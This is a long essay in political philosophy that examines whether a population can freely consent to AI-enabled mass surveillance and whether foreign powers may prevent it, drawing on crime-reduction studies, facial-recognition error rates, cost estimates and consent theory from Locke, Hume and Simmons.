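# Whether a society can freely choose heavy surveillance, and whether outside powers can or should prevent it

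## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Surveillance-heavy governance is rule that depends on routine monitoring of most of the population, not only of suspects. People disagree about whether a society can freely choose to live under it, and about what other countries can or should do when one does. For example, a government might propose cameras in public places, software that matches faces to identity records, and automated reading of messages, promising less crime and better public services in return. If the population agrees, some people would say that settles the matter and that foreigners have no business objecting. Others would ask how the government got that agreement, and in particular whether anyone could safely have refused.

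Most parts of this offer already exist somewhere. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), put the number of surveillance cameras in China above 600 million. They also describe the case of Lao Duan, who lost his job, could not repay a series of loans and was blacklisted. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major intersection, and a nearby billboard showed his face, name and citizen ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

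Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in democracies and autocracies, including number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found features that help authoritarian practice, such as pooling administrative data for police use, under both kinds of regime. They chose the systems partly because English-language documents about them existed, and six systems cannot show how common such features are. But the findings do give reason to doubt that monitoring is harmless wherever a country holds elections.

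### The argument, step by step

The case for leaving the population in the example alone goes roughly like this:

1. A people may decide how it is governed. The section on self-determination tests how far this claim reaches.
2. Surveillance trades some goods, such as safety and convenience, against some costs, chiefly to privacy. The next section asks why an informed person might find the trade worth making.
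3. Some populations know the terms and accept them. Sections on referendums, on public knowledge and on the sincerity of stated support test this.
4. So the choice is theirs. This depends on how individual acceptance can bind everyone, and on whether a population can later take its choice back; each has its own section.
5. So outside powers may not prevent it. The sections on self-determination and on paternalism test this.
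6. And in practice outside powers cannot prevent it. Sections on export controls, and on sanctions, criticism, force and information from abroad, test this.

Some philosophers have strongly defended the trade itself. Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, cites one who argues that the state should watch all citizens everywhere and always, because the police may legitimately gather information about past events anyway. Others appeal to catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear weapons. Königs regards such endorsements as exceptions, but offers a thought experiment that makes them easier to understand. It describes a state whose safeguards rule out leaks and snooping by officials. The state enforces only legitimate laws, justly, and its checks and balances remove any risk that a later government will do worse. Königs feels uneasy about even this state, but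 thinks it would be irrational to object to it.

That result seems fair but narrow. Königs thinks people should worry that someone will look at the data and that someone will misuse it, and the example rules out both by stipulation. A real population has to estimate both risks years ahead, under governments that have not yet taken power. "Knowing the terms" is therefore much harder for surveillance than for something like a speed limit.

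Moving from "they accept it" to "the choice is theirs" also takes more argument than it seems to. Acceptance comes from individuals, and some of them will refuse. A city can hardly leave one pedestrian out of its camera network the way a shop can leave a customer out of its loyalty scheme. So the argument needs a reason why the people who agreed may commit the people who did not. An election might provide one, but Patel's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* rejects the idea that mass surveillance becomes acceptable because an elected leader wants it, or that anyone then has a duty to help. Patel was writing about an American dispute, in which the AI company Anthropic would not let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance, but the point about helping also applies to a foreign supplier. A company that declines to sell face-matching software to a willing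 population has denied that population something, but it is not obvious that the company has wronged anyone.

### Can choose, can prevent, should prevent

The everyday question, "can a society choose this, and can anybody stop it?", runs together matters that need different evidence.

Whether a society "can choose" heavy surveillance depends on whether the choice is free. Beyond a vote, that requires reasons for choosing, a fair way of deciding, information, room to express an honest opinion, and revocability, meaning the practical ability to withdraw the power people have granted. Whether outside powers "can prevent" it depends on whether their measures work, which can be studied through trade records and case histories. Prevention is a matter of degree, since a measure may delay a camera network by three years or double its price without stopping it. Whether outside powers "should prevent"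 it depends on whether those measures are permissible, which trade records cannot settle.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a dictator has imposed the cameras on people who hate them, and a foreign embargo would only make those people poorer. Then nobody chose freely, but outsiders still have no good reason to act, because the remedy does not work. Or suppose a population made an informed choice and depends entirely on imported chips. Then outsiders could easily stop the surveillance, and the dispute is only about whether they may. Arguments in this area often make an invalid inference from "we cannot stop them" to "it would be wrong to try", or from "they never really agreed" to "we may do what we like about it".

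### Consent, self-determination, intervention and paternalism

The definition of surveillance-heavy governance given at the start depends on the words "routine" and "most". A city that logs the number plate of every passing car meets it if its policing depends on the log, but a wiretap on one named suspect, under a warrant, does not. Some people use a stricter definition. A court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, which *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes, describes AI-enabled mass surveillance as the ability to monitor, analyse and act on the behaviour of a whole population continuously and in real time. A state can fall well short of that and still rely on routine monitoring, for instance by having police search last month's plate records only after a burglary.

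**Consent** is agreement that changes what others may do to the person who agrees. It makes the difference between surgery and assault.

- *Actual* consent is consent that somebody gives: a householder signs a form that lets the police use footage from the doorbell camera.
- *Tacit* consent is consent that others infer from conduct. A commuter walks past a sign announcing face recognition and goes through the station gate, and the operator treats this as agreement. The inference is weak if the station is the only way to get to work.
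- *Hypothetical* consent is what a person would agree to. During an epidemic, a health ministry reasons that any sensible resident would accept location tracking, and does not ask.

Hypothetical consent differs from the other kinds because nobody actually gives it. It amounts to a claim that a policy is reasonable, which may well be true. But the argument above is that populations *accept* surveillance, and that requires actual consent or something close to it. People's continued use of streets with cameras does not show that they consent, and neither does an argument that refusing would be foolish.

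**Self-determination** is a people's claim to decide its own political arrangements. If a country votes to replace its monarchy with a republic, for example, neighbours who preferred the monarchy have no say. The claim belongs to the people, but it is nearly always a government that invokes it against foreign critics. This matters only when the government does not speak for the people, because it is then relying on a right that belongs to them.

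**Intervention** is interference, usually coercive, by an outside power in matters a state is entitled to decide. An outside power is any foreign state, group of states, international body or foreign company that can affect how another society is governed. Threatening to cut off a country's credit unless it switches off its face-matching network is intervention, while publishing a critical editorial in a foreign newspaper is not. Refusing to export the chips for such a network is a borderline case, and how one classifies it matters a good deal.

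**Paternalism** is overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. It is *soft* if the choice was uninformed or involuntary, and *hard* if it was informed and voluntary. If a foreign supplier disables the face-matching function in a city's cameras to protect residents who believed the cameras only counted traffic, the paternalism is soft. If the residents had read the specifications and voted for face matching, it is hard and much more difficult to defend. A supplier that disables the function because the police are using it to hunt a minority is protecting some people from others, which is not paternalism.

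### What AI changes

AI-enabled monitoring is surveillance in which software rather than people identifies faces, transcribes speech, links records or flags individuals. Earlier states had to hire or recruit people to do this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), says that one percent of East Germans served as informants for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. Königs cites a higher estimate of about one citizen in thirty. In the 1950s and 1960s, the FBI tracked alleged communists with wiretaps, opened mail, informants and paper index cards. Schneier on Security calls these methods archaic compared with what software now does.

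A rough calculation for a city of one million people shows the size of the change, supposing, unrealistically, that microphones pick up everything residents say. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, used recorders that sampled short snatches of 2,197 people's days, and estimated that men spoke 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, an interview with one of the researchers, gives the overall average as about 12,700. Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found a median speed of 175.9 words per minute in English conversation, including pauses. Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* lists $0.003 per minute for audio that doesn't need immediate transcription, and OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* lists $0.0045.

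| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech per resident per day | 12,700 ÷ 175.9 | 72.2 minutes |
| Speech in the city per day | 72.2 minutes × 1,000,000 | about 1.2 million hours |
| Human listeners, eight hours a day, five days a week | 1.2 million ÷ 8 × 7/5 | about 210,000 people |
| Software at Google Cloud's price | 72.2 million minutes × $0.003 × 365 | about $79 million a year |
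| Software at OpenAI's price | 72.2 million minutes × $0.0045 × 365 | about $119 million a year |

Listening in person would take about a fifth of the city's residents, many times the share of East Germans who informed. The software costs $79 to $119 per resident per year. To match the lower figure, the city could pay each of its 210,000 listeners at most about $375 a year.

A language model must then read the transcripts, which costs less than producing them. Patel puts the price of a decent open model at 10 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At four tokens to every three words, reading the city's 12.7 billion daily words costs about $1,700 a day.

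The inputs are rough. The word counts come from four countries, mostly from the United States, and individuals ranged from under 100 words a day to over 120,000. But if people in another city talked half as much, the number of listeners and the bill would both halve, and the ratio between them would stay the same. Prices vary more. Foster (2026), in *Speech-to-text API pricing guide (2026)*, written for a company that sells transcription, found that most rates for recorded audio in November 2026 were between $0.12 and $0.38 an hour, which would put the city's bill between about $53 million and $167 million. That excludes microphones, storage and the people who check what the software flags. If the software flagged one minute in every thousand, the city would still need about 210 listeners.

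Patel similarly estimates that analysing one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, or some $300 per camera. Having people watch a single camera around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. Patel expects the cost of analysis to fall tenfold each year. That forecast may be wrong, but a large state could already afford the present cost. Footage has also become easier to use, because investigators can now ask questions about it in ordinary language and get answers. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) singles this out as the interesting development.

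Surveillance staff were an expense, but they could also leak information or refuse to take part. Barak worries about AI agents that would do neither, and Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about autocracies. But when software reads the material, hardly anyone sees it. Königs describes a view on which this leaves privacy largely intact, much as a lost diary stays private when a stranger looks after it for half an hour without opening it. Someone who fears a nosy neighbour more than a database could reasonably prefer the software.

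Cheap monitoring also calls into question agreements that people have already made. In the United States, Patel notes, constitutional protection against searches does not cover data that people hand to a bank, a phone carrier or an email provider. The authorities could obtain such data in bulk without a warrant, but lacked the staff to do much with it. Similarly, residents who put up with street cameras ten years ago were in effect accepting an archive that a detective might consult after a robbery. New software can use the same cameras to record where everybody goes, without new hardware on the street or anyone asking the residents again.

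## Why an informed population might accept heavy surveillance

Someone who knows exactly what a camera network records, and has not been intimidated into accepting it, may still want one. A shopkeeper whose street has a break-in every week might accept a record of everyone's movements in return for fewer break-ins. A parent might accept the same record out of fear of an attack that the police could stop only by watching everybody. How good a trade this is for them depends on how large the benefits are, and researchers have measured some of these benefits far better than others.

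### Less crime

The best evidence comes from Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, who pooled 76 evaluations from 40 years of research. Each evaluation compared crime before and after cameras went up, both in the area that got them and in one that did not. According to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a summary for British police that the College updated in 2021, crime fell by 13% on average in places with cameras compared with places without. If a neighbourhood would otherwise have had 1,000 crimes in a year, it would have about 870. The average conceals a lot, though:

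| Setting or type of scheme | Evaluations | Effect on crime |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant effect |
| Violent crime, all settings | 29 | No significant effect |
| Cameras that staff watched live | 54 | 15% lower |
| Cameras with several other measures, such as lighting and fences | 14 | 34% lower |
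| Cameras alone | 36 | No significant effect |

("No significant effect" means that chance could easily explain the difference.) Only six of the 50 studies that checked whether cameras moved crime to nearby areas found evidence that they did.

Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the pooled result. The College of Policing gives the evidence for an overall effect its top rating. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, applied a standard checklist for reviews and rated the same review, by Piza and colleagues, "low", partly because it had not assessed the risk of bias in the individual studies. They also converted the overall effect differently and got a fall of about 10%. The margin of error around the average runs from roughly 7% to 18%, and results vary between studies by much more than chance would explain.

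Evidence conflicts on where cameras work best. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* includes a 2017 review by Alexandrie of seven randomised or natural experiments, which are better at separating the effect of cameras from other causes. Crime fell by 24 to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations but did not fall in parking facilities, nearly the reverse of the pattern in the table. Effects may also wear off. In *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) followed a camera project in Newark, New Jersey, for 11 years and found a significant reduction only in car theft, which fell in the third and fourth years before the effect faded.

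Voters who worry about car theft have some reason to want cameras, and much more reason than voters who worry about being attacked. Gaffney and colleagues found that the financial return on cameras was low on average, partly because a car theft costs its victim little.

Defenders of AI-enabled monitoring can reasonably reply that most of this evidence concerns an older technology. Cameras reduced crime when somebody was watching, and had no measurable effect when they only recorded. Human attention was scarce, and software now provides something like it at a tiny fraction of the cost. I would expect that to help if watching were enough, but the watchers also had to get somebody to the scene, so software that notices ten times as many crimes will not do much for a city that has nobody to send. Gaffney and colleagues describe control rooms in England whose staff saw crimes happening but could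 only ring the emergency number, with no more priority than any other caller.

### Finding wanted people, and the cost of false alerts

These reviews measure the crimes that cameras prevent but not the ones they help to solve. Live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a list of wanted people, mainly helps to solve crimes. The London Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests made with it in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. From October 2025 to March 2026 the force tried cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, in south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, including that of a man wanted for rape. Crime in the area was 10.5%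 lower than in the same months a year earlier, but the force gave no figure for a similar area without the cameras, so something else may have caused the fall.

A voter has to weigh the arrests against the people whom the software flags by mistake. Suppose that a city scans one million faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people, and that the software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce 90 correct alerts and, from the other 999,900 people, about 1,000 false ones. An officer who stops someone because of an alert would therefore have the right person only about one time in twelve. It is accurate to say that this system finds nine in ten wanted people and clears 99.9% of innocent people, but a voter who heard only those two figures would probably be surprised that most of its alerts are wrong.

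The false-alert rate in the example is invented, and it matters enormously. The Metropolitan Police reported a rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. In Croydon there was one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Keeping everything else in the example the same:

| People wrongly flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
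|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the example) | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.0003% (London's figure) | 3 | 90 | 97% |

London's false alert figures seem to be a weak objection to the way the city uses the technology, with cameras switched on for a few hours and officers nearby. Under surveillance-heavy governance, the cameras would run all the time. If each of a million residents passed ten cameras a day, London's rate would produce 30 false alerts daily, or about 11,000 a year. A longer watchlist would produce more, because each face would be more likely to resemble someone on it.

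Police figures also leave out the wanted people who walk past without setting off an alert, since nobody knows how many there are. Operators can set the software to require a closer match, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. A very low false-alert rate may therefore come from good software or from strict settings, and the voter would need to know which.

Even a correct alert may not achieve much. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists six deployments from 19 December 2025 to 15 January 2026, which produced 42 alerts. Officers confirmed none of these as false. Fourteen led to an arrest and another fourteen to no action.

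Errors can also fall unevenly. Eight of ten false alerts in London involved black people. The Metropolitan Police called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18 if half of them were black, but only about one time in 2,400 if a quarter were.

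The harm from a false alert depends on what the police do next. The person in Croydon spoke briefly with officers and went on their way. In a country where the police detain people before checking an alert, the same error could lead to a night in a cell or the loss of a job. People in one country could therefore sensibly accept a system that people in another ought to reject, even if the software is identical.

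### Weak courts and everyday convenience

In some places, surveillance appeals to people because ordinary enforcement does not work. For example, a supplier may win a judgment against a customer who refuses to pay, but the court cannot collect the money. A public blacklist that stops the customer from buying plane tickets may get the supplier paid. Blacklists of this kind are part of China's social credit systems, which are national and local schemes that record the conduct of people and firms and reward or penalise them for it.

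The political scientist Genia Kostka, in *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users and found that 80% approved of social credit systems and 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among older, wealthier, better-educated and urban people. According to Kostka, they approved because they saw social credit more as a way to encourage honest dealing and fill gaps in regulation than as an invasion of privacy.

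I think the lack of a credit bureau or a working small-claims court is a better reason to accept surveillance than foreign critics usually allow. People who can rely on these institutions may underrate what life is like without them. But anyone blacklisted by mistake needs somebody independent to appeal to, and blacklists look most useful where the courts are least able to help. Wealthier and better-educated people may also approve partly because they expect the system to punish somebody else.

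People might also accept surveillance because it is convenient. Facial recognition can open a station gate or let someone pay without a card. Bostrom suggests in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a society might drift into near-total transparency simply because each step is convenient. But much of this convenience does not require a central archive. A gate can compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph and then delete the image, so someone can like the gate without agreeing to let the police keep a record of every journey.

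### Protection against catastrophe

Bostrom's main argument, published in 2019, concerns much higher stakes. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s could not be sure this was impossible until they had done the research.

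The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and international cooperation become far stronger than they are now. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The route from there to surveillance goes like this:

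1. Some discovery may allow one person or a small group to cause mass destruction, using materials too common to take out of circulation.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a country of 100 million people, that is over 100.
3. The threat of punishment does not deter such people, so the police must catch them while they are still preparing.
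4. The police cannot reliably tell in advance who they are, so they must be able to watch everyone.
5. A system that does this takes years to build, and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. So the system may have to exist before anyone knows it is needed.

Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the software flags something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and may send someone to investigate. Bostrom estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. That is not far above the $79 to $119 that transcribing every resident's speech would cost at current prices, although analysing continuous video would add a good deal to the cost of transcription.

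Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The paper acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and it gives no overall verdict. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

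Ordinary objections about privacy look rather small to anyone who accepts the five steps. I think the weakest point in the argument is the move from humanity to a single population. Total surveillance in one country could stop a resident from blowing up a city there, but it could not stop a pandemic that somebody started in a neighbouring country with no such system. Bostrom recognises this, and says that in such a world it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without the necessary controls. A state that refused them out of respect for privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would have grounds to complain that it had too little surveillance, whereas the usual complaint is that a state has too much.

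The argument also applies only to acts that nearly everybody condemns, so it gives no reason to use the same system against jaywalkers or debtors. And there are narrower precautions against the most likely dangers. Bostrom mentions monitoring the staff of certain laboratories, and having a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. Bostrom says these would leave some dangers uncovered, but an informed voter could well want to try them before agreeing to wear a camera.

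Other philosophers have defended general surveillance without supposing a black ball. James Stacey Taylor, in *In Praise of Big Brother* (2005), builds on the state's existing right to evidence about past events, and adds that accurate recordings would protect innocent people from wrongful conviction. But a court calls witnesses only after something has happened, whereas recordings of everyone would already exist, and a later government may want to use them for other purposes. Katerina Hadjimatheou, in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* (2014), argues more modestly that watching everybody can stigmatise people less than singling out a suspect group. That is a real advantage if the resulting stops do not fall mostly on one group anyway.

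### How many people support it

There are good reasons to support surveillance, and many people do. In the best-known comparison, a 2019 survey by Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel, 67% of respondents in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. The survey predates software that can answer ordinary questions about hours of footage, so it is a poor guide to what people think of current systems.

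A more recent comparison asked about a narrower use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, showed 601 people descriptions of three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, human operators watched the cameras. In the second, software identified violations and the people and vehicles involved. The third also displayed offenders' faces, names and ID numbers on roadside screens, much like the billboard that exposed Lao Duan in Beijing. Respondents rated each on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral:

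| Average acceptance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analysis | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analysis with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

The researchers recruited people online and through acquaintances, so these numbers do not represent national opinion. People in all three places liked ordinary traffic cameras about equally, and their views differed only when software did the monitoring. This does not fit well with the idea that Chinese people care less about being on camera.

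Chinese respondents also thought the AI system was more capable, less risky, and clearer about what it did with data than Europeans and Americans did. If those beliefs explain the gap in acceptance, then much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how likely misuse is, and one side could turn out to be wrong. If the gap instead reflects how much people value privacy, there may be no error to correct. The survey can't show which explanation is right, though the argument depends heavily on the answer.

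Support for AI in policing can also come with conditions. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and it measured how people wanted AI regulated, not whether they accepted surveillance. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety from AI harms than one aimed at innovation, and they also preferred safety when the proposal concerned policing. Average support for regulating AI was highest in China, at 5.59 out of 7. So it seems people can be relaxed about AI cameras and still want rules for them. For policing, respondents also preferred rules from governments to rules from technology firms, although a government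 would then be writing the rules for its own officers.

### Who supports it, and why

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. They found that people were more sceptical of AI where it seemed to threaten civil liberties, as in security and surveillance, than where it helped a professional such as a doctor. They also found that people's confidence in an institution can take the place of confidence in the AI system it uses. This makes sense because most people have an opinion of the police, but hardly anyone can inspect the software the police use.

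People with low social trust also tend to support surveillance more. Those who expect strangers to cheat them whenever possible have more to gain from a system that watches strangers. Support is perhaps most likely among people who trust the authorities but distrust their neighbours, and their choice can be understood without assuming they were brainwashed. Bostrom suggests that surveillance could allow forms of cooperation that a lack of trust now prevents.

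Surveillance could also produce some of the distrust that makes people ask for it. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), found that people in East German counties with more Stasi informers still trusted others less after reunification. The effect may not carry over to cameras, because the informers were neighbours and colleagues.

People may also accept surveillance because they expect little else. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which Detroit residents regarded surveillance as "better than nothing". That attitude is rational for people whose police respond slowly or not at all. But it also reflects how few options they had, and they might have preferred faster patrols or better street lighting if anyone had offered them.

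### What support figures cannot show about free choice

Surveys on whether people accept facial recognition usually leave out the alternatives they might accept. Europeans in the traffic study were neutral on average about AI analysis but clearly preferred human operators. A government could truthfully report that they did not oppose AI analysis, and a survey that didn't offer both options would have missed their preference.

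The figures also don't show whether support came before the cameras. Wang and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain why people everywhere accept conventional traffic cameras to a similar degree. If so, a government could install a system first and expect approval to follow. That approval might be genuine, but it could not have been the government's reason for installing the system.

It would also take separate evidence to show that respondents knew what they were approving and felt able to give another answer. Although 67% said yes, a third of respondents did not, and the cameras would record them too.

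Two cities can show the same approval for face-matching cameras even if only one gave its residents a chance to reject them. Suppose that 70% of residents approve in each. In the first city, the council published the error rates, proposed a cheaper plan without face matching, and would have dropped the cameras if it had lost the vote. In the second, the cameras went up without notice, and a polling company surveyed residents a year later.

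## How individual acceptance becomes a decision that binds everyone

A resident who says "I don't mind the cameras" gives up their own complaint, but not anyone else's. A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, limits consent to matters in which only the person consenting is normally free to act. People can therefore let the police read their own letters, but not their neighbour's. If 70 of 100 residents approve of face matching, the city has permission from at most 70 of the 100 people its cameras film.

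This justifies watching everyone only if the other 30 also agreed in some sense, or if there is a reason the decision binds them even though they didn't.

### Locke: join first, then accept the majority

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), held that nobody comes under political power without their own consent, and also that a majority may decide for everyone. These claims are consistent because the people who form a political community all agree to join it, and joining means accepting what most of them later decide. Locke thought it would be hopeless to require unanimity every time, because illness and business would keep some people away, the rest would disagree, and the community would fall apart almost as soon as it began. On this account, residents who voted against the cameras had still agreed to settle such matters by voting.

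But hardly anyone alive has joined a state in this way, and Locke held that parents cannot bind their children. For later generations he relied on tacit consent. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents to obey its laws, whether by owning land, lodging there for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway". Locke's traveller consents even without a posted notice, but is otherwise much like the commuter who walks under a sign about face recognition.

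Locke thought the obligation to obey ends when the enjoyment does, and that a foreigner could live quietly under a government for a lifetime without becoming a member of the society, because membership takes an express promise. So even for Locke, using a street only obliges a person to obey the law while there, and does not make them one of the people in whose name the majority acts.

### Hume's sleeping passenger

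David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we can infer people's consent only if they believe they have a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next cannot simply leave the country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man stays because leaving would mean jumping into the ocean, so his staying does not show that he accepts the captain's authority.

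Hume also distinguishes willingly accepting something from choosing it. By his reckoning, a majority of seven hundred people settled the English succession in 1688 for nearly ten million. He did not doubt that most of the ten million were content, but they had not been allowed to decide, and the new government punished those who refused to submit. Likewise, if a city measures approval only after its cameras are up, the results can show that residents accept the cameras, but not that they chose them.

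Hume, however, offers critics of surveillance little support. He called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it had very seldom existed. If hardly any law rests on the agreement of the people who live under it, the lack of agreement is not a special objection to a camera network, because it would apply equally to income tax.

### What silence would have to look like

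Simmons thinks that tacit consent is real but uncommon. His example is a company chairman who announces a new time for the next board meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The board members have agreed by staying silent. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count, and the station sign does badly on them:

| Condition | Face-recognition sign at the only station |
|---|---|
| People know that the situation calls for their consent | Many commuters won't read the sign, or will take it as mere information |
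| They have a reasonable time to object and know how | The sign offers no way to object |
| They know when that time runs out | No such time exists |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | They can object only by staying away |
| Objecting does not cost them too much | Staying away may cost them a job |

A city could do better by sending every household a reply form with a deadline, but it would then have to stop filming the people who returned the form, which it cannot do.

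Simmons also distinguishes consent as an attitude from consent as an act. Approval is an attitude, but only the act creates rights and obligations, and it does so whatever the person feels about it. The 80% approval that Kostka found for China's social credit systems therefore does not measure how many people consented. Simmons similarly argues that the average voter probably does not intend to consent to anything, even if they like the candidate.

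A state might try to turn residence into real consent by asking all its citizens, on reaching adulthood, whether they wish to stay. Socrates describes Athens as having such an arrangement. Simmons doubts that it would work, even with help for people too poor to move, because most people value family, friends and home most and would have to leave them behind. Leaving is even less useful to someone who wants to avoid cameras, since the next city may have them too.

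Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by reading tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can defeat. Davis holds that people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote, which would explain why registered voters can be held to a result they dislike. A government that relies on the presumption alone has a weaker case, because a resident who writes to object to the cameras has supplied contrary evidence.

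Another way to defend Locke is to appeal to fairness instead of consent. Simmons cites H. L. A. Hart's principle that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Residents whose bicycles are no longer stolen might then owe it to their neighbours to put up with being filmed. But they could not have refused the benefit. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that if neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, they cannot oblige a listener who never asked for the broadcasts to spend a day running it, even if he enjoyed them.

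### Why nobody can opt out alone

Simmons mentions another possible solution, that a government might be legitimate for the citizens who agreed to it but not for the others. This can't work for cameras, which record people whether or not they agreed. It works badly even for data that people hand over individually, because information about one person is usually also information about someone else.

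Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, as with clean air. In *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015), Fairfield and Engel argue that privacy has some of these features. People who are careless with their own data expose their friends and relatives too, and bear only part of the resulting harm. Priscilla Regan made a related argument in *Legislating Privacy* (1995), that it is hard for any one person to have privacy unless everybody has a similar minimum of it.

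Genetic data is the clearest case. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a DNA database covering about 2% of a population could match nearly anyone in that population to a third cousin or closer relative, even if everyone else refused to take part. That year, police in California used this kind of search to find Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, through DNA his relatives had put online.

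Refusing can also draw suspicion. Suppose that 9,500 of a town's 10,000 adults let the police see where their phones are. After a burglary, the police can use the records to rule out those who were elsewhere, but they can't rule out any of the 500 who refused. Those 500 become the obvious people to question, even though the police have learned nothing new about them. Each neighbour who agrees makes that group smaller and refusing a little harder.

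Some of the loss falls on society as a whole rather than on particular people. In *What Privacy Is For*, Cohen (2013) argues that privacy protects the play and experimentation that produce innovation, so intrusions that individuals hardly notice can still harm society.

Fairfield and Engel are fairly hopeful that communities can manage public goods without heavy-handed government. In experiments, people contribute to public goods well above the rates that standard economic theory predicts, and they do better when they can talk to each other or penalise free riders. In *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, Regan (2016) called for more analysis of the platforms on which groups interact, and discussed what kind of government intervention might be necessary. Pressure from neighbours seems particularly weak when the government is collecting the data, because residents can shame someone who points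 a doorbell camera at their windows but can't do much to the police.

None of this shows that surveillance is wrong. Safe streets are a public good, as privacy is, and a resident who hates the cameras still benefits if they reduce car theft. If neither privacy nor safety can be provided to each person separately, somebody has to set one level of each for everyone. That is a good argument for deciding together, but it doesn't settle how much surveillance to have.

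### Equal votes in place of consent

Why should the larger group choose? Marmor points out in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that few things become good only because most people want them, and that who ends up in the majority can look almost accidental.

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that democratic decisions get their authority from public equality, which means that people can see they are being treated as equals. This authority does not depend on consent. People who share a society need common laws but disagree about which laws are just, and each has a fundamental interest in having others respect their judgement. If one group imposed its view, everyone else could see that the group ranked them lower. An equal vote settles the disagreement, and even the losers can see that it treats them as equals.

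People who voted against the cameras are bound by the result without having agreed to it. They may still think the majority was wrong and campaign to have the cameras removed, but they may not exempt themselves. A resident who paints over a lens after losing the vote is giving their own opinion more weight than anyone else's.

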